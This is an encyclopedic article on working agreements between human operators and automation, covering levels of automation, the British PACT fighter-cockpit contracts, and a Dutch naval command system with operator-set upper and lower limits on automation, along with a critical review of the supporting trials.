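# Working agreements between human operators and automation

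## What a working agreement is

A working agreement is an explicit arrangement, made in advance, between a human operator and an automated system on who does which task, with what authority and under what conditions. The operator works with the automation and is responsible for the task. For example, an officer on a warship may decide before her watch that the computer will label airliners that keep to known routes and that she will label unknown aircraft herself. If the computer keeps to this, the two have a working agreement. Researchers developed the idea for fighter cockpits and naval command centres, and others have since applied it to robots, airline dispatch and AI agents.

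The split in the example follows from how naval identification works. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski describe a command team that watches "tracks", the computer's records of the aircraft and vessels around the ship. The team judges whether each one is friendly, neutral or hostile from its height, speed, manoeuvring and adherence to an air lane. An unknown track takes a good deal of thought, because the operator has little information about it and must keep returning to it. The officer in the example hands over the many easy cases and keeps the few hard ones.

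### The parts of an agreement

A usable agreement has to settle seven things. The right-hand column fills them in for the ship, with made-up terms.

| Part | What it settles | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Whom the terms cover | The officer on watch and the ship's computer |
| Task | The piece of work | Giving each aircraft an identity |
| Scope | Which cases the machine may handle | Aircraft in a known air lane, no others |
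| Level of automation | How much the machine does and how much say the operator keeps | The computer applies the label; the officer can overrule it |
| Conditions for change | What may raise or lower the level, and how far | With more than thirty aircraft in view, the computer may also suggest labels for unknown ones |
| Duty to inform | What the parties must report to each other | The computer flags any airliner that leaves its lane |
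| End | When the terms lapse | At the end of the watch, or when the officer cancels them |

It is easy to overlook an agreement's scope, meaning which objects it covers. An officer identifies each aircraft separately, so she can hand over the identification of some aircraft and keep others. De Greef and Arciszewski had trouble dividing naval work by task alone, and found that users readily understood a division by object (this aircraft, that vessel). The parties also need to break the work down in the same way. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes a British research cockpit in which pilot and computer worked from one shared model of the tasks, so that the computer could always recognise what the pilot's instructions referred to.

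What the computer must report depends on its level of automation. In the British scheme, a computer that only advises must give the pilot advice, though at the lowest advisory level only on request. One that acts with the pilot's permission must also give feedback on the action and a warning if the action fails. At full automation, the computer must provide only an on/off indication and failure warnings, with further detail if the pilot requires it. This gives a busy pilot less to read, but the pilot also gets the least information at the highest level of automation.

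Some researchers call the arrangement a contract, but the comparison only partly fits. The parties to a legal contract can sue and be sued, whereas a computer owns nothing, can't pay damages and bears no liability. If it mislabels an airliner, a person or organisation has to answer for the mistake. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, hold that the human always keeps ultimate responsibility for what a system does. Other researchers use "responsibility" in a different sense, which can confuse newcomers. Taylor and colleagues write of delegating responsibility for performing tasks to the computer, and de Greef and Arciszewski of a machine that takes over the human's responsibility for certain tasks. In both cases, the word makes sense only as the job of carrying out the task.

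The operator or her organisation sets the terms of a working agreement, and the software enforces them. The machine does not agree to anything in the ordinary sense.

A working agreement divides work between an operator and a computer in terms that the operator can read and set. This distinguishes it from a design choice, in which an engineer divides the work when designing the system. Pilots in the British cockpit could choose levels before take-off and look up the circumstances, stored in the computer, that would trigger a change. The distinction is not sharp, but terms that only the manufacturer can edit and nobody on board can find amount to a design choice, even if they are called an agreement.

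### Levels of automation and stages of a task

Of the seven parts, the level has the longest history. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten levels in 1978, when writing about remotely operated undersea machines. At the lowest level, the person does everything without the computer's help, and at the highest, the computer decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person. In the wording that later became standard, a computer at level five carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, while a computer at level six allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. If a distracted operator doesn't respond, the machine therefore does nothing at level five but acts at level six. Any level at which the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the operator stops it is a veto level, and an operator who accepts one has promised to pay attention.

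Later schemes make do with fewer steps: the British cockpit had six and the Dutch naval system four.

A single number is too coarse for most jobs, because a job has several stages and a machine may be good at only some of them. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and acting. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Its automation is fairly high in the first three stages and low in the last, so that the crew keeps control over carrying out a specific action.

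*Designing by Degree*, a study of an uncrewed naval vessel, put the same idea to experts in the field, who compared three ways of dividing the work. In the first two, the human delegated either tasks or goals throughout, while the third mixed levels of automation across the stages of a decision. The experts found that the mixed design best matched operational, regulatory and technical realities. Their judgement of the designs is weaker evidence than a measurement of crews at work, but it agrees with how THAAD divides its stages. So a level of automation written into an agreement means little unless the terms also name the stage. "High automation for identification" could mean a computer that collects radar returns unaided, or one that decides unaided that an aircraft is hostile.

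### Who may change the level

Under static allocation, the designer sets the level of automation, and it does not change during the work. With adaptable automation, only the operator can change the level. Adaptive automation changes its own level, for instance when its measurements suggest that the operator has too much to do.

Static allocation is the simplest and has well-documented drawbacks. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list over-reliance, fading skills and reduced situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. It also suits work that comes in bursts poorly. A level of automation set for a quiet night will leave the officer swamped when thirty aircraft appear, while one set for thirty aircraft will give her nothing to do on a quiet night. De Greef and Arciszewski think idleness can be as dangerous as overload, because attention slips.

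Adaptable automation leaves the operator in charge of changing the level of automation, but she has to notice her own overload and act on it. De Greef and Arciszewski think an overloaded person will very likely neglect the extra job of switching. Adaptive automation removes that burden, but it needs a trigger, the event or measurement that changes the level. A trigger may be a critical event, such as a hostile missile coming within a set distance before the crew has engaged it. It may also be a drop in the operator's performance, a bodily sign, a model's estimate of her mental load, or a combination of these. All of these triggers have flaws. Bodily signs, for example, lag behind the workload they are supposed to track, and a high reading may come from someone who is coping well by trying harder.

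A working agreement can go with any of the three. It matters most for adaptive automation, where the operator can approve in advance the rules by which the machine will change its own level of automation. Taylor and colleagues include such operator-agreed rules among the ways to set a level, along with standing defaults, choices made during flight planning and changes made in flight. These rules somewhat blur the distinction between adaptable and adaptive automation, because the machine changes the level but the pilot has already decided when it may do so.

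### Trust calibration

An operator needs a fair idea of what the machine can do to draw up sensible terms. Trust calibration means matching her trust to the machine's actual abilities. The usual definitions come from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it.

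Trust is an attitude, distinct from how people use a machine. In 1997, Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse as relying on automation where one should not, and disuse as neglecting it where it would help. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and undertrust disuse, but trust does not always determine behaviour. An officer with forty aircraft on her screen may have no time to check the labels and so accept them without trusting them.

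An officer also has to calibrate her trust separately for each kind of case. Suppose the computer labels 99 in 100 airliners correctly but only 70 in 100 unknown aircraft. If she judges it by its record on airliners, she will trust its labels for unknown aircraft far too much. She can record the difference in the agreement's scope.

Overtrust is hard to avoid with a machine that is usually right. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people in a simulated battle had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the choice to the participant. Three others recommended pairings, by ranking all the options, showing the best three, or showing only the best one. The recommendations were correct 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent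 in the other. Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the list of facts. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation, because the rarer the errors are, the more likely people are to follow one uncritically. Crocoll and Coury had likewise found in 1990 that imperfect recommendations harmed performance more than imperfect information did.

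These were simulations, and the harm came when the advice was wrong, so they do not show that recommendations do more harm than good overall. They do suggest that a good track record is a poor reason to stop checking, and that the terms of an agreement should depend on how serious an error would be as well as how often the machine is right.

### Why settle the terms in advance

Suppose the ship's computer is adaptive and has no working agreement with the officer. Forty aircraft appear, the officer's reactions slow, and the computer starts labelling unknown aircraft to reduce her workload. When she looks back at the screen, an aircraft she has never examined is labelled "neutral". She may not realise that the computer added the label. Even if she does, she is still responsible for a judgement the computer was never assigned to make.

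Charles Billings and David Woods raised the first of these worries in 1994, when they criticised adaptive automation for making systems less predictable. Other researchers have disputed how far the criticism holds. Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) aimed to address the second worry in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*. Users of their system set the least and the most automation allowed for a task, so as to avoid "unwanted appropriation of responsibility by the machine". The same difficulty arises in air traffic control, where Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues are working on a digital assistant that takes over non-critical support tasks from controllers. They write its modes as explicit logic so that people can govern what it takes on.

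Agreeing on terms in advance is most clearly useful when the operator may be unable to give instructions. From the late 1980s, researchers considered a "safety net" for fighter pilots who faint under high acceleration or lose their sense of which way is up. The computer would take control until the pilot recovered. Operators accepted the idea guardedly, with doubts about its reliability and tactical use, and Taylor and colleagues recall that the need to override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". Under a prior agreement, the pilot decides on the ground what the computer may do if he later cannot fly, so the computer is following his instructions when it takes control.

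Agreeing on terms in advance does not remove all surprise. A pilot who has forgotten the terms will be as startled as one who never set any, and terms that looked sensible in planning can turn out wrong in the air. Many agreements therefore need a way to renegotiate, a procedure both parties follow to change the terms while work is under way. Renegotiating takes time and attention in the middle of a busy task, which is a fair objection to the whole approach.

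### Where the term comes from

The idea grew out of research on adaptive automation, which William Rouse and others had proposed in the 1980s. Around 2000 the British Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project introduced "contractual autonomy". It borrowed the word "contract" from aircrew in co-operative air defence and used it in a scheme called PACT. Arciszewski and colleagues wrote of "working agreements" in 2009, when they could find no example in the literature of adaptive automation in operational use. In 2017 researchers working for the US Navy turned the idea into a design pattern, a reusable template of the kind software engineers write for recurring problems, and modelled it on air traffic control's letters of agreement. Writers also use "work agreement", "contract" and "interaction contract" for much the same thing.

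## A fighter pilot's contracts with the cockpit computer

The Cognitive Cockpit was a simulator of a single-seat fast jet, in which a British government laboratory at Farnborough tested ways for a computer to help an overloaded pilot. It combined three programs. A situation assessor tracked the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. A cognition monitor estimated how well the pilot was coping from his brain waves, heart rate, gaze and handling of the controls. A tasking interface manager compared their outputs with the mission plan, chose what to show the pilot and carried out the tasks he had delegated. He delegated them through a scheme called PACT, short for pilot authorisation and control of tasks.

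### Why pilots distrusted a safety net

Pilots' doubts about the reliability and tactical use of the earlier safety net carried over to the project. In combat, a computer that rolls the aircraft level to save an unconscious pilot might do so in front of a missile. Taylor and colleagues list the parts of the net that did reach service as automatic protection against high acceleration, flight controls that prevent dangerous manoeuvres, and ground-proximity warnings. None of these has to assess the pilot's condition. The missing part was a system that could reliably detect when he was no longer fit to fly and then act.

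Penney reports in *Increasing volumes of data means pilots must be helped to make decisions* that researchers at the same defence agency were also concerned about "automation surprises", in which the machine does something unexpected and the pilot loses confidence in it.

PACT let the pilot give the computer a job much as he would give one to another skilled crew member. Each contract limits what the computer may do in a particular task. When the computer takes over under a contract, it is following the pilot's own instruction, so he has less reason to be surprised. This answers the objection about authority but not the one about reliability, because the computer can still misread the pilot's condition however carefully he has chosen his contracts.

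### The six levels

| Level | What the computer may do | Authority the pilot keeps | Information the computer owes him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Automatic | Carry out the task by itself | He can interrupt | An on/off indication and failure warnings; more only if he requires it |
| 4 Direct support | Announce an action and carry it out unless he revokes it | He can revoke the action | Feedback on the action; a warning if it fails |
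| 3 In support | Advise, and act if he authorises it | He accepts the advice and authorises the action | Advice beforehand, feedback afterwards, a warning if the action fails |
| 2 Advisory | Advise | He decides whether to accept the advice | Advice beforehand |
| 1 At call | Advise when he asks | Full | Advice on request |
| 0 Commanded | Nothing | Full | None, since he does the task himself |

The names of levels 1 to 4 come from army terms for the support of land forces, which the team expected military users to find familiar. The biggest step is from level 3, where the computer backs up the pilot, to level 4, PACT's veto level, where the roles are reversed.

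A level can come from the pilot's standing defaults, his flight planning, a change he makes in the air or a rule he has agreed to in advance. In the air, he can change a level with buttons on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or his voice. He can apply a level to a single task or to a group of related tasks, and he can question or override an automatic change.

### Releasing chaff

Chaff is a cloud of reflective strips that an aircraft releases to confuse radar. In Taylor and colleagues' example, chaff release has a default level of 5, so the computer releases it without requesting the pilot's permission. If less than 30 percent of the chaff remains, the level may fall to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1.

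The paper doesn't explain why the contract has these terms, but part of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. While there is plenty of chaff, wasting some does little harm and releasing it late could lose the aircraft, which favours full automation. When chaff runs low, waste matters more, and level 4 gives the pilot a chance to save what is left without making every release wait for him. The reason for allowing level 2 but not level 3 is less clear. The gaps show that a PACT contract can list permitted levels individually, whereas the naval system of Arciszewski and colleagues sets a lower and an upper bound. A later British system, COMPACT, turned agreements of this kind into rules that a machine can check.

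A control-station display built for the demonstration sorts tasks into completed, active and pending. It shows each task's default level alongside the levels to which the task may rise or fall, and marks unavailable levels in reversed contrast.

A pilot under attack would have little time to look up the conditions for each change. Taylor and colleagues wrote a storyboard, a scripted mission with a timeline, in which a surface-to-air missile system's radar picks up the aircraft on its way home. The pilot then gets four short messages in under ten seconds.

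| Message | Level | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Option jam" | 3 | The computer does not jam the radar |
| "Option beam right" | 2 | The aircraft does not make the evasive turn |
| "Auto chaff" | 5 | The computer releases chaff |
| "About to chaff" | 4 | The computer releases chaff, after a pause in which he can cancel |

The last message appears because the first release has taken the supply below 30 percent. The change from "auto" to "about to" means that the pilot now has a veto, and "option" means that nothing will happen without him. A pilot who knows this vocabulary doesn't need to remember the level of each task.

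Next in the storyboard, the chaff system fails. The computer reports the failure, as the contract requires, and the pilot looks down to restart the system. He doesn't notice an incoming missile, and the computer has to repeat a spoken warning until he acknowledges it. The computer then begins an automatic evasive manoeuvre at level 5, which the pilot interrupts with his own manoeuvre five seconds before impact. He survives, helped by another countermeasure that sets off the missile 200 metres away. The episode illustrates the right to interrupt. It also illustrates a drawback of the duty to inform, because the failure warning drew the pilot's eyes away from the missile.

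### When the pilot loses track of which way is up

Spatial disorientation is a false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. According to US Air Force figures cited by Taylor and colleagues, it accounted for 20.2 percent of the most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000, with 60 deaths and losses of over $1.4 billion. It can come on without warning. When an aircraft is nose-down and accelerating, the forces on the pilot's inner ear can feel like those of level flight. A look outside would correct the illusion, but a pilot busy with a map may not look.

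The researchers distinguish three conditions and propose different levels for each. The table gives the level that each system reaches after the change.

| Pilot's condition | Flight controls | Ground-collision avoidance | Re-planning the mission | Defensive aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware that he is disoriented (Type I) | 2 | 3 | No change | 3 |
| Aware of it and trying to cope (Type II) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
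| Aware of it but unable to recover (Type III) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A pilot who is unaware of the problem is the hardest to detect, because he is calm and shows no physical sign of trouble. The best clue is that the aircraft is drifting off its planned path and nothing in the pilot's behaviour suggests that he means it to. A struggling pilot shows stress and makes corrections. A pilot who has fainted is silent and does nothing, and the researchers group him with those who cannot recover.

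The storyboard's main case is the unaware pilot. A second missile has damaged the aircraft, fuel is leaking, and he is studying a new route while the aircraft loses height. The computer raises the flight controls from level 1 to 2, which lets it advise him unasked, and tells him to check his altitude. It raises ground-collision avoidance from 2 to 3 and tells him to check the flight plan, which he does, and he climbs. The computer then raises the levels for flares and electronic countermeasures from 3 to 4, but lowers the level for missile-avoidance manoeuvres from 3 to 2 because fuel is short. When he asks why the levels have changed, it answers "Reduced pilot capacity - SD countermeasure" (SD is spatial disorientation).

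A separate timeline covers the pilot who cannot recover. The aircraft rolls left past 25 degrees, then 45, then 95. The computer warns him about his altitude, heading and attitude, then tells him to roll right and pull up, as the level for the flight controls rises in stages from 1 to 4. A pilot who can still cope rights the aircraft himself after the 95-degree roll in the other timeline, but this pilot doesn't. The roll reaches 145 degrees, nearly upside down, with the nose 18 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft 1,000 feet above the ground. The computer announces "Auto recovery", warns him to brace and returns the aircraft to level flight.

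The takeover happens at level 4, so the pilot can still revoke it unless he is unconscious, in which case level 4 works like level 5. A conscious pilot can cancel the recovery if the computer has misclassified a deliberate dive as a loss of control. But a disoriented pilot can also cancel a recovery he needs because he is convinced that the computer is wrong. PACT accepts some of that risk so that pilots can stop a mistaken takeover.

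### Does consent before the flight justify a takeover?

The argument for letting the computer take over is that the pilot chose this when he was fit to do so, and that he understood the danger. At 1,000 feet and upside down, he has no working judgement to overrule, and he will hit the ground unless the computer takes over. Similarly, a patient may leave instructions for treatment in case she later cannot speak, and Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. PACT is less restrictive than Odysseus's arrangement, since a pilot who is awake can call off the recovery.

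Recent evidence favours asking the pilot when he is able to answer. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once on a simple simulator. In some sessions the software suggested taking over a task and left the decision to the aviator, and in others it took the task without asking. The aviators understood the situation better and trusted the software more when the choice was theirs. They were all alert, so the experiment doesn't directly apply to a pilot who has passed out. For that case Vogl and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler's argument that a forced takeover can be a vital safety net. Under PACT, the computer similarly advises and offers help while the pilot can respond, and takes over only when he apparently can't.

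The most serious objection is that the pilot agrees to a takeover if he is incapacitated, but the computer can only infer incapacitation from its measurements. A pilot maneuvering hard to escape a missile may be stressed and silent, and may be flying upside down near the ground on purpose. If the computer took over then, it would be doing something he never meant to allow, even if the contract technically covered it.

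Measuring a pilot's condition remains difficult. D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Engagement Profiling of Pilots in High-Speed, High-Threat Scenarios*, recorded the brain activity of eight US Army test pilots over 24 simulated flights and found that individual responses varied widely. Vogl and colleagues instead calculated workload from the known demands of their tasks, because they considered it not yet technically feasible to turn noisy bodily signals into decisions about automation.

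The pilot's consent may also be weak. Taylor and colleagues allow for "implicit or explicit pilot consent", and implicit consent could mean little more than leaving the default settings unchanged. An air force could require its pilots to accept certain terms, which would make the agreement closer to an order. A pilot also cannot consent for others whom an automatic manoeuvre might endanger, such as the crew of an aircraft flying beside him.

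Consent doesn't settle who is responsible for the result either. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports that US civil aviation rules make the pilot in command legally responsible for a flight's outcome, however much automation is in use. Military pilots fly under different rules but face a similar difficulty, because they may have to answer for a manoeuvre the computer flew while they were unconscious.

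Airline pilots still resist giving up authority. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* defends the pilot's role as an independent decision-maker, and African Pilot (2026) describes a paper arguing that pilots must always be able to override cockpit AI. PACT formally meets that demand, since the pilot can interrupt even level 5, but a pilot who has fainted cannot do so.

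On balance, prior consent can justify a narrow kind of takeover, where the pilot knows the trigger, the signs of incapacity are strong, the computer only brings the aircraft to safety, and the pilot can take back control. It is a much weaker justification for the last row of the table, which also raises mission re-planning and defensive aids to level 4. A pilot who agrees to be rescued from a dive hasn't obviously agreed to a new route through defended airspace.

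### The demonstration and later trials

The evidence for PACT in 2002 was a demonstration and a walk-through on paper. On 23 March 2001 the team showed the Ministry of Defence a mission involving defensive aids and re-routing, which one RAF test pilot had repeatedly flown with success. The team had made the mission hard enough to defeat a pilot without such help, but Taylor and colleagues report no comparison flights without it. They later adapted the storyboard for their paper and added the disorientation, so the recoveries described above are proposals. They expected systems that can tell the three conditions apart in "the near future".

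The demonstration shows that the software could run such contracts and that one expert could work with them, but it can't show how often the computer would misjudge a healthy pilot or whether ordinary squadron pilots would remember the contracts' terms under fire. Taylor and colleagues describe the pilot-agreed plans as "provably correct", but proving that software follows a plan doesn't prove that it judges the pilot's condition correctly. They also suggest that preventing disorientation could save the full $1.4 billion and all 60 lives in the Air Force figures, which assumes that the system never fails.

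QinetiQ, the company that took over most of the team, later put six pilots through six ground-attack missions in a simulator, according to Adams (2005), *Empathetic Avionics*. The pilots could choose their level of automation beforehand, and the level rose as their mental load increased. Dickson, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, told Adams that the help seemed to have improved survivability but that more trials were needed to confirm this. Adams doesn't name PACT, though the cockpit had six levels from fully manual to fully automatic. The article gives no survival figures and mentions no test of disorientation or unconsciousness, so the trial mildly supports adaptive help in general but provides no evidence for the takeover.

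The US Navy and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA built their own version. In *The Cognitive Cockpit*, Kollmorgen, Schmorrow and colleagues (2005) describe PACT as a way for the pilot to "negotiate" with the system. They replaced QinetiQ's sensors, partly because they found it too complex to train them for each individual. Adams reports early results from a trial by the same Navy laboratory and contractor, in which the pilot had to approve every intervention. Targeting had improved by 200 percent and there had been no friendly fire, but the experiment was unfinished. The interventions also came at random, so even a good final result couldn't show that the sensors could detect when a pilot needed help.

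Kollmorgen and colleagues were more successful at deciding when to switch help on than when to switch it off. When the computer takes over some of the work, the pilot's workload falls. The sensor readings then suggest that he no longer needs help, so the computer hands the work back and his workload rises again. They call this a yo-yo effect. Handing control back after a takeover is more delicate still. The British design has a panel where the pilot can report his own condition, but a pilot recovering from a faint may be a poor judge of whether he is fit to fly.

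## Upper and lower limits on automation in a naval command centre

The naval combat management system of Arciszewski and colleagues, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, is software that helps a ship's command team follow what is around them and respond to threats. The team can hand over some aircraft and vessels to the computer and keep others. The computer may change the level of automation only between the lower and upper limits that the team has set in advance.

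The upper limit restricts what the computer can do while the officer is too busy to watch it. If she allows it only to advise on unknown aircraft, it will never label one for her, even with forty on the screen. The lower limit guarantees her some help when the level of automation falls, so she doesn't have to handle every airliner herself during a quiet hour. If she sets both limits at the same level, the level can't change.

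### Dividing the work by track and task

Besides identifying a track, the command team combines the sensor readings that form it, works out what type of craft it is, judges how dangerous it is, keeps watching it and, if necessary, engages it. Neerincx's (2009) lecture slides, in *Intelligent User Experience Engineering*, show that the Dutch system can hold a separate level of automation for each task on each track. An officer could let the computer work out that a vessel is a patrol boat and still decide herself whether it is a threat.

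Forty tracks with six tasks each make 240 combinations, far too many to set one at a time. Setting levels of automation for kinds of track is more practical. Neerincx draws this as a chart with one attribute of a track on each axis, such as speed and distance from the ship. Each region of the chart has its own level. When the workload rises, the regions with more automation expand to take in more tracks, so the computer handles more of them and the officer handles fewer.

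### Two records of the same situation

The officer and the computer both work on identifying tracks, and their conclusions are stored separately in what de Greef and Arciszewski call the user's and the system's world views. The computer works out a track's identity whether or not the officer is dealing with it, so she can always look up its answer. It also compares the two world views and can alert her when they differ.

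Suppose the officer labelled an aircraft neutral ten minutes ago, and it has since left its air lane, descended and turned towards the ship. The computer's record now lists it as suspect, while hers still lists it as neutral. For De Greef and Arciszewski, a significant difference like this suggests that new information has probably come in and that her judgement may be out of date. The computer could also be wrong, since it relies on its sensors and databases alone. In Neerincx's description, the officer's record takes precedence over the computer's.

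The four levels then follow from whether the computer writes its answer into the officer's record and whether it alerts her.

| Level | Does the computer write in the officer's record? | Does it alert her? |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | No, but she can look up its answer | No |
| CONSENT | No | Yes, when the two records differ |
| VETO | Yes | Yes, so that she can step in |
| SYSTEM | Yes | No |

Neerincx adds a fifth level, MANUAL, at which the computer gives no support.

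At CONSENT, the computer points out a disagreement and the officer decides whether to change her record. The name can mislead because it suggests that the computer proposes an action and waits for approval. The work passes from the officer to the computer between CONSENT and VETO, because from VETO upwards a label can enter her record without her doing anything.

At the SYSTEM level, this happens silently. The officer's record then contains judgements she has never seen, and comparing the two records can't expose mistakes in those judgements, because the computer wrote both entries. As a partial remedy, Neerincx proposes that when the level of automation drops again, the screen should mark the tracks the computer has handled so that the officer can inspect them.

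### What raises and lowers the level

De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish two reasons for giving the computer more to do. In global aiding, the officer has too much work, so the computer takes over the tracks she least needs to watch and returns them when her workload falls. In local aiding, she has missed or put off one urgent case, perhaps without being overloaded, and the computer helps with that case only.

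Global aiding relies on an estimate of the officer's workload, based partly on her performance. Her performance is measured by the number of differences between the two records and the time she takes to respond to alerts. A growing number of differences suggests that she is falling behind.

De Greef and Arciszewski (2007) found in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* that response times alone are a poor trigger for changing the level of automation. They applied such a trigger to recordings of Dutch warfare officers. Over three scenarios, one officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to respond to an alert, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty of that average) of 3 seconds. They added the two figures to set the threshold for more help at 35.9 seconds. In one scenario, the officer exceeded this threshold on seven of 21 alerts, and a trigger that fires that often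 would keep changing the level of automation.

Part of the problem is that the threshold depends on the standard error, which equals the standard deviation of the response times divided by the square root of their number. Four times as many alerts would therefore halve the standard error. With enough data, the threshold would be barely above the officer's average, and many ordinary responses would exceed it. The standard deviation would be a better measure of whether a single response is unusually slow. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that the trigger also needed other information.

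The system estimates mental load from the traffic around the ship. In Neerincx's model, mental load depends on the share of time a person is occupied, how much they switch between tasks, and how difficult the thinking is. The total number of tracks gives an idea of the first two. For difficulty, the system counts tracks that are unknown, suspect or hostile. In 2007 de Greef and Arciszewski rated hostile tracks as only moderately demanding, because crews handle them by set rules. By 2009 they rated these tracks among the most demanding, because a hostile craft doesn't necessarily attack and the officer has to judge what it intends.

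The labels also give a clue to why an officer is behind. Many "pending" tracks, which she hasn't yet looked at, suggest that she is short of time, whereas many "unknown" tracks, about which there is too little information, suggest that she is short of data. The computer can also project each track's course to estimate how many will enter her sector in the next few minutes, and offer help before she falls behind.

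De Greef and Arciszewski tested the link between traffic and workload on 18 students at a simplified workstation. The students dealt with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way, and rated their workload every 100 seconds. The ratings rose clearly at each step. Since the number of tracks and the number of hostile ones rose together, the test can't separate their effects.

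The workload of experienced crew was harder to gauge. In trials with eight members of the Dutch navy, participants responded more slowly and left more tracks waiting in scenarios with more ambiguous tracks, yet they rated their workload no higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept their effort steady by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the extra risk. One participant said his workload should have been at the top of the scale for much of the time, because he hadn't got all the work done. An officer may therefore report a comfortable workload while the number of unidentified craft grows, and a trigger based on her rating would not detect the backlog.

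Unanswered alerts can also be a misleading sign of overload. In the harder scenarios, warfare officers left more alerts unanswered than their assistants did. De Greef and Arciszewski attribute this to training, because assistants learn to build a complete picture while officers learn to concentrate on the dangerous cases. An officer may be prioritising sensibly with a backlog that would indicate overload in an assistant, so the threshold should depend on who is at the screen.

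Including the traffic in the trigger should also help with the yo-yo effect that Kollmorgen and colleagues encountered in the cockpit. When the computer writes its label into the officer's record, the count of differences between the two records falls whether or not she has caught up. If the trigger used only that count, the computer might hand the work straight back. The number of aircraft around the ship doesn't fall just because the computer is handling some of them.

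Local aiding works as a safety net and depends mostly on distance. The designers set critical ranges in advance, such as the range by which the crew should have identified every track, the range by which they should have responded to a hostile missile, and the minimum range of a weapon, inside which it is useless. In *Design for responsibility*, De Greef and Leveringhaus (2015) describe an anti-ship missile that comes over the horizon 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and will hit the ship in 100 seconds. If an officer took 35.9 seconds to respond to the first alert, the missile would travel nearly 11 kilometres in that time.

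The crew should decide beforehand whether the safety net may exceed the upper limit on automation. If it may, the computer can take on a task that the officer has kept for herself, and she needs to know when. Otherwise, the computer can only repeat its warning, even as a missile approaches.

### An invented agreement for three kinds of track

The following agreement is invented. It covers only identification, on a frigate patrolling off a busy coast.

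| Kind of track | Officer idle (lower bound) | Officer overloaded (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner in a known air lane | VETO: the computer labels it and tells her | SYSTEM: the computer labels it without telling her |
| Fishing boat in its usual waters | ADVICE: she labels it and can look up the computer's answer | VETO: the computer labels it and tells her |
| Unknown aircraft outside the lanes | ADVICE: she labels it and can look up the computer's answer | CONSENT: she labels it, and the computer alerts her if it disagrees |

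Early in the watch there are three airliners, two fishing boats and one unknown aircraft. The officer labels three tracks herself and glances at three announcements about airliners, which gives her enough work to stay attentive but not much more.

Two hours later there are 25 airliners, ten fishing boats and five unknown aircraft. If the levels had stayed at their lower bounds, she would have 15 tracks to label and 25 announcements to check. The computer detects that she is overloaded and raises all three levels to their upper bounds. She now has five tracks to label and ten announcements to check, plus an alert whenever the computer's assessment of an unknown aircraft differs from hers. The computer will not label those five tracks, however busy she becomes.

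Then one of the airliners leaves its lane, so the computer is no longer allowed to label it. The officer's record still lists it as neutral, the label the computer wrote there. The computer's own record now lists it as unknown, and the difference produces an alert.

This works only if the computer puts each track in the right row. A hostile aircraft that kept carefully to an air lane could get a neutral label without anyone looking at it. An officer who allows SYSTEM for airliners accepts that risk in return for 25 fewer announcements.

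### The trials with naval officers

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) reports the main test of the system, with four naval warfare officers and four warfare officer assistants. After a day of instruction and practice, they worked at four touch screens connected to a simulated ship. Each scenario lasted about 20 minutes. Two involved conventional air and surface warfare, and two involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack amid civilian traffic. The officers had to identify tracks, defend the ship, steer it and direct a helicopter.

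In some runs the automation stayed at CONSENT, while in others it was adaptive and could change its level with the workload. De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx report that adaptive automation raised efficiency by 60 percent overall and by 65 percent in the more complicated asymmetrical scenarios, in which the opponent is not a regular navy.

"Efficiency" here most likely means the time taken to identify tracks. In his lecture, Neerincx defines efficiency as the resources a job requires, such as time and mental effort. He reports that tracks took less time to identify in the adaptive runs, while workload stayed the same. The 60 percent figure is still ambiguous. If identification took 60 percent less time, a track that used to need 100 seconds would need 40. If the speed of identification rose by 60 percent, the same track would need about 62 seconds.

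At VETO and SYSTEM the computer enters some labels itself, almost instantly, so the average time can fall even if the officers work no faster on the rest. Hostile tracks also got their labels sooner, though the statistical evidence is weaker than for tracks overall. Neerincx found no change in how many labels were correct or in the officers' observed awareness of the situation.

De Greef and Arciszewski's account of the same trials mentions no difference in subjective workload or trust. The workload result fits the idea that officers hold their effort steady, since they could have used the time they saved to cover more of the surrounding sea. But the trials had only eight participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate increase or decrease. The same caution applies to the 2010 finding that adaptive automation had no negative side effects.

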